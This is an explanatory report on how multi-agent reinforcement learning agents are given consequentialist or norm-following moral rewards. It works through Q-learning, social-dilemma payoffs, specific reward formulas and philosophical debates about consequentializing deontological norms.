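# Consequentialist and Norm-Following Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

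## Background: learning agents, social dilemmas and moral theories

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each action, an agent receives a number called a reward, and it learns to favour actions that have led to higher rewards. The designer decides what the reward measures and can use it to give the agent a moral orientation. A *consequentialist agent* has a moral signal that depends on the outcomes of actions, such as the payoffs that both players in a game receive. A *norm-following agent* has a moral signal, or a set of allowed actions, that depends on whether an action conforms to a rule, regardless of the outcome. An agent's *moral class* is whichever of these two types it belongs to. Researchers usually compare the two classes in social dilemmas, which are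 games where an individual's interests conflict with the group's.

### Learning from reward

At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, which describes its situation, and takes an action $a_t$. The environment responds with a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $s_{t+1}$. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A good policy has to look past the next reward, so the agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

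$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 3 on every step forever gives a return of 30. With $\gamma = 0$, only the first reward counts, so the return is 3.

Most of the agents discussed here use Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as it knows how. After each step it corrects that estimate. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the correction in its standard form:

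$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_a Q(s_{t+1},a) - Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value on the left. The term $\max_a Q(s_{t+1},a)$ is the highest estimated value among the actions available in the new state. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the agent's previous estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that error the agent corrects in each update.

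In the 2023 experiments, $\alpha$ is 0.01, $\gamma$ is 0.90 and every estimate starts at zero. If an agent cooperates, earns 3 and returns to the same state, its estimate for cooperating there rises from 0 to 0.03. If the same thing happens again, the bracketed term is 3 + 0.027 − 0.03 = 2.997, and the estimate rises to about 0.06. After a thousand repetitions it would be about 19, still well below the true value of 30. Because learning is this slow, the length of a training run can affect an experiment's results.

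The agent must also try actions that look poor, or it will never discover that it has misjudged them. Under an "ε-greedy" policy, it acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. Tennant and colleagues lower ε from 1 to 0 over the run. In their two-player games, the state is the pair of moves from the previous round, so there are four states and two actions, and the agent's estimates fit in a table of eight numbers. A table becomes impractical when there are many states. *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) studies populations of 16 agents, each of which picks a partner after seeing the last move of the other 15. This gives 32,768 possible states, so a neural network, called a deep Q-network, estimates $Q$ instead.

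### Several learners at once

A single Q-learner in a finite environment with fixed probabilities will find an optimal policy if it explores for long enough, but this is no longer guaranteed when a second learner is present. Researchers usually model this case as a Markov game. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) defines the two-player version by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probabilities of the next state, and a reward function for each player. It also includes an observation function, because each player may see only part of the state. Transitions and rewards depend on both players' actions, so each player's return depends on both policies.

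Consider an agent whose opponent has answered cooperation with cooperation for several hundred rounds and then starts to defect. The rules and payoffs are the same as before, yet an action that used to earn 3 now earns 1, and the agent's stored estimates are out of date. As it corrects them its own behaviour changes, and this alters the environment that the opponent is learning in. Leibo and colleagues assume that each learner treats the other simply as part of a shifting environment and does no reasoning about how the other learns. They accept this as a form of bounded rationality, since they want to know what social effects a given learning rule produces, and real environments shift too. One practical result is that researchers often cannot calculate in advance where such a system will settle. They have to run it and look. (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) give a book-length treatment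 of the field in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.)

### Three dilemmas and their payoffs

In the games used here two players choose at the same moment, without communicating, between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). Four letters name the possible payoffs to a player: R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating with a defector, and T for defecting against a cooperator. When one player defects while the other cooperates, the outcome is *exploitation*. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

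- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the exploited player.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.
- T > R, or P > S, or both.

The last condition gives players a reason to defect. If T exceeds R, a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, a motive the literature calls greed. If P exceeds S, a player does better by defecting against a defector, a motive called fear. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S. Both terms describe differences between payoffs, not feelings in the agent.

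The 2023 study uses three games. In the table the first letter and the first number belong to the first player.

| Game | CC | CD | DC | DD | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 5, 5 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | −1 | 1 |

Both motives are present in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player who defects gets 4 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other player defects, so in a single round defection is better by one point whatever the other player does. But if both defect, each gets 2 points instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

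In the Volunteer's Dilemma, also known as Chicken, greed gives players a reason to defect but fear does not. Each player would rather the other did an unpleasant job, but if neither volunteers, both get the worst payoff in the game. With these payoffs, a player who considers only the current round should defect if the other is more likely than not to cooperate, and cooperate otherwise.

In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who cooperate catch a stag, worth 5 to each, while a hunter who defects can catch a hare alone. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a reliable partner, so greed is not a reason to defect. The only reason is fear of an unreliable partner, because a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets only 1. Cooperation is the better choice when the other player is more likely than not to cooperate.

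Tennant and colleagues repeat each game over many rounds, and this repetition changes which strategies earn the most reward. For example, suppose the opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always cooperates has a return of 30, while one that always defects earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each later round, for a return of 22. A purely self-interested player can therefore have good reason to cooperate if the opponent responds to its conduct, but a learning opponent may or may not do so.

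Payoff totals from the two studies are not comparable because the studies use different payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The 2024 population study keeps the 3 and the 4 but replaces the 1 and 2 with 0 and 1, so the payoffs are 3,3 for CC, 0,4 for CD, 4,0 for DC and 1,1 for DD. Greed and fear are still 1 each, but defection reduces the group's total more. Exploitation yields a joint payoff of 4 instead of 5, and mutual defection yields 2 instead of 4.

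The three games are symmetric, but the definition does not require symmetry. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) states the conditions for each player separately, so players with unequal payoffs can also face a dilemma. A more serious limitation is that these games reduce cooperation to one move. Leibo and colleagues built a game called Gathering, in which two players collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam that earns no points but removes the rival for a while after two hits. After 40 million training steps, the agents were highly aggressive where apples were scarce or where a hit player stayed out for long, and less so where apples were plentiful. No single action in Gathering counts as defection, so the researchers had to measure how often a policy fired the beam, and their definition sorts policies by thresholds on such a measure. This matters particularly for norm-following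 agents, because a rule against defection is much harder to write when defection is a pattern of conduct than when it is a single labelled move.

### Game reward and moral reward

The payoffs in the table are the *game reward*, also called extrinsic reward, which the environment provides. A *moral reward* is a signal that the agent computes for itself, according to its moral class, and then learns from. It is one kind of intrinsic reward, which researchers had already used to give learning agents social preferences such as a dislike of inequality. In the experiments of Tennant and colleagues, the moral reward replaces $R_{t+1}$ in the Q-learning update, and the rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

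Suppose an agent defects in the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that cooperates in both this round and the previous one. Whatever the agent's type, the game rewards are 4 for the agent and 1 for the opponent. A *Selfish agent* learns only from its own game reward, so it receives 4. An agent whose moral reward is the joint payoff receives 5, less than the 6 it would have received from mutual cooperation. An agent penalized for defecting against someone who has just cooperated receives a negative reward. The same event therefore pushes the three policies in different directions. Even when no agent learns from the game rewards, experimenters can use them to measure how well each player and the pair did.

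Tennant and colleagues use "moral agents" only for agents that are not selfish. They grant that this is a convention and that selfishness could also count as a moral position, egoism.

### Three families of moral theory

The moral rewards draw on three traditions in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. Its best-known form is classic utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if and only if no available alternative would produce a greater balance of good over bad for everyone. A utilitarian can therefore condemn a broken promise only because of the harm that follows.

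Deontological ethics judges choices by something other than the states of affairs they bring about. The encyclopedia entry *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that, on familiar versions, a choice is right if it conforms to a moral norm, and some choices remain forbidden however good their effects. The agent must obey the norm rather than maximise overall obedience to it, so it may not break the norm once even to stop others from breaking it five times. This requirement is hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises a return whatever the reward measures.

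Virtue ethics puts character first. The encyclopedia entry *Virtue Ethics* (2003) defines a virtue as a deeply rooted disposition to notice, feel, choose and act in certain ways for the right reasons. Someone who acts honestly only out of fear of being caught does not have the virtue of honesty, so it is reckless to attribute a virtue to a person based on a few observed acts.

The same entry compares the three theories using the case of a person in need. A utilitarian would justify helping because it maximises well-being, a deontologist because it follows a moral rule, and a virtue ethicist because it is charitable. All three recommend the same act, so someone who saw only the act would learn little about the helper's theory. This report does not treat virtue-based learning agents as a third moral class, because in Tennant and colleagues' scheme a virtue can itself be based on outcomes or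 on a norm.

### Why researchers put moral learners in dilemmas

By 2023, many studies had given learning agents social preferences to make them cooperate, but most examined one preference at a time. In some of these experiments, prosocial agents did well with each other, but other types of agents exploited them. Tennant and colleagues warned more broadly that a designer who builds a single moral theory into an agent from the top down, without considering which agents it will meet, may produce a society of exploiters and defenceless victims. They knew of no study in which consequentialist and norm-based agents learned against one another. They instead worked from the bottom up, giving agents different moral rewards and observing what behaviour emerged.

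Social dilemmas suit this purpose because self-interest and the common good conflict in them. In a game where the two coincide, a selfish agent and a moral one could behave identically, and the experiment would not distinguish them. Simulations can also test some old objections to moral theories, such as that consequentialism permits sacrificing a few to benefit the many, or that blindly obeying a narrow norm does harm. These tests are rough because the agents, as their designers admit, are very simplified versions of the theories behind them.

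In their 2024 study, Tennant and colleagues moved from isolated pairs to mixed populations, where an agent's next opponent may follow a quite different morality from its last. They did this partly because different organisations are likely to build different principles into their systems, which will have to interact and may keep learning as they do.

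## What makes a learning agent consequentialist or norm-following

### Two axes

Tennant and colleagues classify their agents by two properties of the moral reward. The first is whether the reward is based on outcomes or norms, which separates consequentialist agents from norm-following ones. The second is whether the moral standard is external, coming from society, or internal, coming from the agent's own values or virtues.

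| Agent | What its moral reward depends on | Outcome or norm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the two players' payoffs | Outcome | External or internal |
| Deontological | Whether it defects against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round | Norm | External |
| Virtue-equality | How nearly equal the two payoffs are | Outcome | Internal |
| Virtue-kindness | Whether it cooperates | Norm | Internal |
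| Virtue-mixed | A weighted sum of the equality and kindness rewards | Both | Internal |

The researchers do not place the Selfish agent in this scheme, but its reward is its own payoff, so it belongs with the Utilitarian on the outcome-or-norm axis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* similarly lists its human counterpart, ethical egoism, among the consequentialist theories. Ethical egoism is the view that people ought to do what is best for themselves.

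A virtue-based agent can be either consequentialist or norm-following, because a virtue can be a concern for a result or a commitment to a way of acting. When both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 2 points. The Virtue-equality agent receives its full moral reward because the payoffs are equal, while the Virtue-kindness agent receives none because it is rewarded only for cooperating. The word "virtue" in their names refers to the source of the standard, not to what the reward measures. Because a person usually has more than one virtue, Tennant and colleagues added the Virtue-mixed agent, which gives equality and kindness equal weight in their main experiments.

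Outcome-based and norm-based agents differ in when their moral rewards can be computed and in how those rewards respond to changes in the payoffs. A norm-based agent (Deontological or Virtue-kindness) could compute its moral reward as soon as it had chosen a move, because the only other information it might need, the opponent's previous move, is already part of the state. An outcome-based agent (Utilitarian or Virtue-equality) has to wait for the opponent's current move, because the payoffs depend on both moves. Suppose the designer raises the payoff for exploiting a cooperator from 4 to 10, which means the game no longer meets the definition of a social dilemma. The joint payoff is now 11 when exactly one player defects, compared with 6 when both cooperate, so the Utilitarian agent gets a larger reward when either player exploits the other than when both cooperate. The Deontological agent's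 penalty does not change.

The source axis has no such counterpart in the code. The Utilitarian has both labels but only one reward formula. A designer could redescribe Virtue-kindness as obedience to a social rule, "always cooperate", without changing any code. Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, assigns the ethics to the designer in every case, so on his account no agent's standard is really its own. The agents he describes behave ethically but do no ethical reasoning. A deontological agent of this kind neither discovered nor chose its rules, and it does not follow them for the sake of the moral law, which Kant would require.

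It also follows that the designer and the agent can fall into different classes. Bench-Capon discusses a scenario based on the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, in which anyone who plays all summer must beg a worker for food in winter or die. If everyone plays, nobody survives. A designer might build in the rule "work in summer" purely because of those consequences. An agent rewarded for obeying the rule would still be norm-following, because its reward would not depend on who survived the winter.

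### How earlier work divided

Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) made much the same distinction in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a review of research published before January 2024. Their search of seven databases returned 605 papers. They report keeping 62 in the introduction but 48 in their account of the method. They called a system deontological if researchers had codified social norms and then had the agent optimise a utility function, and consequentialist if the paper mentioned no codified rules or norms.

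On this basis their table lists 12 deontological papers and 11 consequentialist ones. Another 13 took their standard from human values or evaluations, four drew on virtue ethics and five specified no theory. (Two papers appear in two groups.)

These counts are only a rough guide. Most of the papers did not state an ethical theory, so the reviewers had to infer one, and they partly used "consequentialist" as the default. One team wrote four papers about the same game, in which rubbish blocks an agent's way and the agent must learn to take it to a bin instead of throwing it at others. The reviewers put two of these papers in each class. Researchers also tended to compare their systems with a baseline that had no ethics rather than with a system based on a rival theory. The early literature therefore provides weak evidence about how the two classes differ in behaviour.

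The review shows that designers often express ethics as a reward, listing 22 papers that modified the reward function and eight that modified the policy. Five of the 12 papers it classes as deontological are in the reward-function group. A philosopher could reasonably object to calling their agents deontological, since each one maximises a sum of rewards.

### Is every reward maximiser a consequentialist?

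A reinforcement learner ranks possible futures by their return and looks for the action that leads to the best one. Act-consequentialism has the same form. In the encyclopedia's definition, an act is right ultimately because no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. The form stays the same even if the ranking is unusual and puts futures containing broken promises at the bottom, so on this argument the Deontological agent is also a consequentialist.

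Philosophers call the general move "consequentializing". James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which Campbell Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*, is to take whatever features of an action a moral theory treats as relevant and build them into the consequences. If promise-breaking is wrong according to the theory, a broken promise counts as a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, broken promises get "lexically prior" weight, which means outcomes are compared on that point first and everything else only breaks ties. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that a method of this kind works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory and yields the same verdicts as that theory about which acts are right.

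The recipe must count the act itself, as well as its effects, as part of the outcome. It must also handle cases like the encyclopedia's example of Abe, who can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If broken promises are simply bad, two are worse than one, so Abe should break his, but common-sense morality holds that he should not. Consequentializers usually respond by making the ranking relative to the agent, so that Abe ranks his own broken promise below two broken by other people. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, this requires nothing extra because each agent has its own reward function. The Deontological agent's penalty, for example, applies only to its own defections.

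Brown thinks this relativity gives up too much. By his definition, a theory is consequentialist only if a single ranking of outcomes, shared by everybody, yields all its verdicts. If rights are constraints on each person's own conduct, and Ann must choose between an outcome in which only she violates a right and one in which only Ben does, she ought to choose the second. Ben, facing the same choice, ought to choose the first. No shared ranking can produce both verdicts. By this standard, two Utilitarian agents are consequentialist because they maximise the same sum. Two Deontological agents are not, and neither are two Selfish agents, since each Selfish agent ranks outcomes by its own payoff. Brown's definition therefore divides agents differently from the classification used by Tennant and colleagues, and could not simply replace it.

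Brown derives two further limits that apply even to a single learner. The first rules out moral dilemmas, situations in which every available action is wrong. Someone who holds several absolute prohibitions may have to accept that such situations exist, but a maximiser choosing from a finite list always has at least one action that scores no lower than the rest. (Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible anyway.) The second limit, called dominance, is that if one option is right and another wrong in some choice, the wrong one can never become right while the right one is still available. Brown's counterexample is a "satisficing" rule that permits any option worth at least 80% of the best. Among options worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so 100 passes and 80 fails. If 60 replaces 120, the threshold falls to 80 and both pass. An agent that maximises fixed values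 cannot reproduce those verdicts.

Brown's limits show that consequentialism has real content, but they do little to separate the Deontological agent from it. The agent's norm is not to defect against someone who has just cooperated, and this never creates a dilemma. It seems better to concede that the agent is a maximiser in form.

Philosophers disagree about whether the form matters. In later work Dreier argued that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible situation are mere notational variants, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are two names for one temperature. If so, the distinction between consequentialism and its rivals is empty. Other philosophers hold that theories can give the same verdicts but different explanations of what makes an act right. The encyclopedia compares a believer who thinks that God wills everyone to keep the Ten Commandments with a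 consequentialist who ranks any outcome in which the agent breaks a commandment below any in which the agent keeps them all. Both condemn the same lies, the believer because lying goes against God's will and the consequentialist because of where the outcome ranks.

In human ethics, it is hard to settle whether, say, breaking a promise is wrong because the outcome ranks low, or the outcome ranks low because breaking a promise is wrong. With a learning agent, anyone who has the code can check. The Deontological agent ranks futures entirely by its violations and how soon they occur, so without the norm it would have no ranking. The Utilitarian agent ranks them by payoffs and needs no norm. Norm-following can be restated as ranking outcomes, and consequentialism can also be restated as following a rule. As the encyclopedia notes, one can "Kantianize" utilitarianism by assuming that an act shows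 proper respect for humanity exactly when it maximises happiness. Similarly, a Utilitarian agent can be described as obeying the rule "maximise the joint payoff". Since either class of agent can take the other's form, the difference between them lies in what the reward depends on.

This reply works only if "outcome" is defined narrowly, to include payoffs and other effects but not the act itself. Under the broader definition that consequentializers prefer, every reward depends on outcomes. Some cases are borderline even under the narrow definition. For example, "Never leave the other player with less than 2 points" is a rule, but whether an agent has broken it depends on the payoffs. An agent rewarded for following this rule is probably best classed as consequentialist, even if its designer calls it norm-following.

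### Where a penalty and a prohibition come apart

Some philosophers consequentialize for purely practical reasons. Seth Lazar, for example, restates his deontological theory in terms of outcomes so that he can apply decision theory when information is imperfect. He doesn't need to claim that the outcomes explain why acts are wrong. A designer who turns a norm into a penalty is in a similar position. But the restatement has to give the same verdicts as the original theory or norm, and a discounted penalty does not always do so.

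Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 5 for each violation and has a discount factor of 0.9, the values that Tennant and colleagues use. It has made three promises, one due now and one due at each of the next two steps. The agent must break either the first promise or both of the others. No other rewards are at stake.

$$\text{Violate now:}\quad -5$$

$$\text{Abstain now:}\quad -(0.9 \times 5 + 0.9^2 \times 5) = -(4.5 + 4.05) = -8.55$$

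The maximiser breaks the promise, which a strict deontologist forbids even though breaking it reduces the number of violations. The device used in Abe's case doesn't work here because all three promises are the agent's own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still debated whether a consequentialist can explain why it would be wrong to violate a constraint to minimise one's own violations.

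Raising the penalty does not change the agent's choice. At 500 per violation, for example, the comparison is 500 against 855. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, by S. Andrew Schroeder, describes an absolute constraint against lying as roughly telling each agent to assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. In the case of the three promises, assigning infinite disvalue to each violation makes both options infinitely bad, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

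A lower discount factor does help. The agent abstains if $\gamma + \gamma^2 < 1$, which holds when $\gamma$ is below about 0.618. For it to abstain even when violating the norm now would prevent one violation at every later step, $\gamma$ has to be below 0.5. But discounting this steeply also makes the agent short-sighted about everything else it is supposed to learn.

Schroeder's description of consequentializing allows value to be relative to time as well as to the agent. At each step, the agent would then rank a violation at that step as worse than any number of later ones. For a Q-learning agent with only a moral reward, this amounts to setting $\gamma$ to 0. The agent then abstains, as the deontologist requires, but it does not try to avoid situations in which it will have to violate the norm. Alternatively, the designer can remove the forbidden action from the set of choices, so that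 the agent cannot choose it to avoid later penalties, however large their sum.

In the 2023 experiments, the Deontological agent can always cooperate and is never penalized for it, so a policy of constant cooperation has a return of 0, the highest possible. Once the agent has learned an optimal policy, it therefore does what a strict deontologist with the same norm would do. The difference between a penalty and a prohibition matters when violations can become unavoidable, as with the three promises, or when another reward competes with the penalty.

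### Which parts of a learner can be right or wrong

In the example of the three promises, "wrong" could apply to the single act, the whole policy or the number that the agent receives. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, try to answer which it is with metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies concepts such as rightness, goodness and reasons, both in morality and in other domains such as self-interest. They distinguish four main families of these concepts and match them to the parts of a reinforcement learner.

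| Family | Examples | Distinctive feature | Parts of the learner it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic | Right, wrong, required, permissible | No degrees | State-action pairs, policies |
| Evaluative | Good, bad, better, neutral | Comes in degrees | State-action pairs, policies, reward signals |
| Fittingness | Appropriate, justified, warranted | Concerns whether a response "gets things right" | State-action pairs, policies |
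| Reason-related | A reason for, a reason against | Counts towards a verdict without settling it | Reward signals |

They consider five possible bearers of moral status: states, actions, reward signals, learning algorithms and policies. Their main candidates are policies, reward signals, and actions paired with the states in which the agent takes them. They give no moral status to states alone or to learning algorithms. They also set aside virtue and vice as less directly relevant to designing such agents.

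A state-action pair can be good or bad in two senses. Locally, it is good if its reward is positive and bad if its reward is negative. Globally, its status depends on the optimal policy, so a locally bad pair can be globally good if it belongs to that policy. Knoks and Slavkovik also treat the optimal policy as the natural reference point for calling an action right. In the example of the three promises, breaking the first promise is locally bad because it carries a penalty of 5, but it is globally right because the optimal policy includes it. A strict deontologist would reject that conclusion, even though the reward function contains only the deontologist's own norm. Knoks and Slavkovik note that in research on normative multi-agent systems, which studies how agents reason with explicit norms, it is natural to call behaviour moral insofar as it complies with a given set of norms. By that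 standard, breaking the first promise is a violation even though it is part of the optimal policy.

Reward signals come in degrees, so they cannot represent right and wrong, but they might represent reasons. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of a person who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and passes a drowning child. The child's danger is a reason to stop, and the promise is a reason to go on. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise is still a reason, which explains why the person owes the friend an apology. A single reward combines the two reasons into one number for each action in each state, so they can no longer be told apart. Knoks and Slavkovik find this unsatisfactory because reasons normally come in different kinds and are more than numbers to be added up.

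Their discussion of reasons also supports the outcome-or-norm axis. They report wide agreement that most ethical theories share a common structure of reasons and overall verdicts, and that the substantive disputes are about which facts count as reasons. The axis captures much the same difference, since the Utilitarian and Deontological agents differ in whether their reward depends on payoffs or on a breach of the norm.

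Knoks and Slavkovik hold that a learner's behaviour can be called moral only if the learner has a moral reward function separate from the one representing self-interest. Tennant and colleagues' agents meet this condition, because each moral type learns from a moral reward in place of its own game payoff. The Pac-Man agent built by Noothigattu and colleagues lacks a separate moral reward. It switches between a policy trained to score points and one trained on human demonstrations of play without eating ghosts. The rewards inferred from those demonstrations mix the intended moral penalties with ordinary rewards for eating dots, so Knoks and Slavkovik find no principled basis for calling any of the resulting behaviour moral or immoral.

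They are more favourable to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who give an agent several reward functions, one for each value, and rank the values in a strict order. This allows for different kinds of reasons. But the order is fixed, even though a promise might matter more than someone's welfare in one situation and less in another. One of the values is also the agent's own achievement, which looks more like self-interest than morality. Unless achievement is ranked last, the agent will sometimes sacrifice moral values for it.

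A separate moral reward function may not reward sensible behavior. Knoks and Slavkovik say that Abel and colleagues use one in "Cake or Death", a toy problem in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. The best policy is to ask first and then do whichever is ethical. In one of the two possible states, killing three people earns a moral reward of 3, so the reward function treats killing them as the right thing to do in that state.

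## Reward functions for consequentialist agents

A designer needs to check a moral reward's formula outcome by outcome to avoid errors like the one in "Cake or Death". *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) takes two useful terms for this from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology. The "given matrix" contains the game's rewards, and the "effective matrix" contains what each outcome is worth to a player who also has preferences about how others fare.

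The table gives effective matrices for the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma, with the agent's own move first. The designer chooses the weights α, β and w, and the formulas for each row are below. The last two columns show which move earns more in a single round.

| Reward | CC | CD | DC | DD | Against C | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (game reward) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | D | D |
| Utilitarian | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | C | C |
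| Virtue-equality | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | C | D |
| Inequity aversion | 3 | 1 − 3α | 4 − 3β | 2 | C if β > 1/3 | D |
| Social value orientation, 45° | 3 | 1 − 31w | 4 − 31w | 2 | C if w > 0.032 | D |
| Social value orientation, 90° | 3 − 45w | 1 − 14w | 4 − 76w | 2 − 45w | C if w > 0.032 | C if w > 0.032 |

### The sum of payoffs

The Utilitarian agent M, playing against an opponent O, receives the sum of their game rewards:

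$$R_M^{\text{moral}} = R_M^{\text{game}} + R_O^{\text{game}}$$

Cooperating raises this sum by 1 whatever the opponent does, from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 4 to 5 against a defector. The gain against a cooperator follows from the definition of a social dilemma, which requires that 2R > T + S. The gain against a defector requires that T + S > 2P, which is true of all three games in the 2023 study but not of every dilemma. For example, in some Stag Hunts a hunter who defects by going for a hare always gets 2, and a hunter left waiting for the stag gets 0. If the opponent defects, the joint payoff is 2 if the agent cooperates and 4 if it defects, so a Utilitarian agent does better to defect.

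The sum of the players' payoffs doesn't show who gets what. When a Utilitarian agent cooperates with a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it gives up 1 point and the defector gains 2. This increases the Utilitarian agent's moral reward, so it has no incentive to stop the exploitation.

Larger groups bring further difficulties. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, object that an agent trained on a joint reward gets credit for things it did not cause, and that this worsens as the group grows. If four other agents are picking apples, the fifth receives reward for standing still, and it has trouble working out what its own actions contributed. They add that the collective reward may be unavailable, for example for privacy reasons, and that agents trained on it become overfitted to the particular partners they trained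 with. (They also had a reason specific to their project. They wanted to learn how altruism emerges from individuals, and a joint reward assumes it from the start.)

### Equality of payoffs

The Virtue-equality agent receives 1 minus the absolute difference between the payoffs, divided by their sum:

$$R_M^{\text{moral}} = 1 - \frac{|R_M^{\text{game}} - R_O^{\text{game}}|}{R_M^{\text{game}} + R_O^{\text{game}}}$$

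Tennant and colleagues describe this reward as a two-agent variation of the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The reward is 1 when the payoffs are equal and 0 when one player gets everything. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 if either player exploits the other, and 1 if both cooperate or both defect. The agent therefore does best by matching its opponent's move, and has no reason to prefer 3 points each to 2 points each.

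This also makes the reward hard to learn from. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 0.6(2p − 1) more than defecting. That difference is zero when p is one half, and p is roughly one half early in training, when a learning opponent is still choosing at random. For a Utilitarian agent, cooperating always earns 1 more than defecting. The lack of an early signal may partly explain why Virtue-equality agents converged so slowly in the 2023 experiments. In the 2024 populations they never became fully cooperative, which Tennant and colleagues attribute to the equal payoffs of mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

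The formula is also sensitive to where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff leaves the dilemma unchanged, but the payoffs from exploitation become 11 and 14, and the equality score rises from 0.4 to 0.88. Negative payoffs cause a worse problem, because an unequal outcome can score higher than an equal one. If the payoffs are prison sentences and exploitation gives one player three years and the other none, the payoffs are −3 and 0, and the score is 1 − 3/(−3) = 2, higher than the score for equal sentences. A designer who uses this reward has to keep all payoffs non-negative and never let both be zero.

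### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues start from a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games often refuse unequal divisions. For player $i$ among $N$ players with payoffs $r_1, \dots, r_N$, it is:

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i B_i - \beta_i A_i$$

$$B_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j > r_i}(r_j - r_i), \qquad A_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\, r_j < r_i}(r_i - r_j)$$

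The player's reward is its own payoff minus two penalties. The weight α applies to $B_i$, the disadvantageous inequity when others have more, and β applies to $A_i$, the advantageous inequity when the player has more. Researchers loosely call these envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β in most people, though Hughes and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents' payoffs differ by 3 when one defects and the other cooperates. If the opponent cooperates, the agent gets 4 − 3β for defecting and 3 for cooperating, so cooperating is better if β exceeds 1/3. If the opponent defects, the agent gets 2 for defecting and 1 − 3α for cooperating, so defecting is better for any α of zero or more, and more envy (a higher α) widens the margin.

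The inequity-averse agent therefore does best to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, a pattern known as conditional cooperation. This pattern comes entirely from payoffs, since the reward formula has no term for the opponent's past moves or for whether a move is right or wrong. It resembles the Deontological agent's norm against defecting on a recent cooperator, but the two rewards differ against a defector. The Deontological agent receives no penalty for either move, whereas the inequity-averse agent gets a lower reward by cooperating than by defecting.

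Of the two motives defined earlier, greed falls from 1 to 1 − 3β and fear rises from 1 to 1 + 3α. A β above 1/3 turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, the agent should cooperate if it expects cooperation with a probability above 2/3. Increasing α to 1 raises that threshold to 8/9. Envy can be more harmful in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A lone volunteer receives 2 − 3α, so when α is above 1/3, the agent prefers mutual defection to volunteering alone, even though mutual defection gives both players their lowest original reward.

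The original function applies to games with a single decision. In a longer game, two players who eat equally many apples will rarely eat them at the same moment, and a step-by-step comparison would register inequality each time. Hughes and colleagues solve this by comparing running totals in which older rewards fade:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a second parameter that controls how quickly past rewards fade. The penalties use $e_i$ and $e_j$ instead of the payoffs, but the agent's own reward is not smoothed. The agents observe every player's running total at every step.

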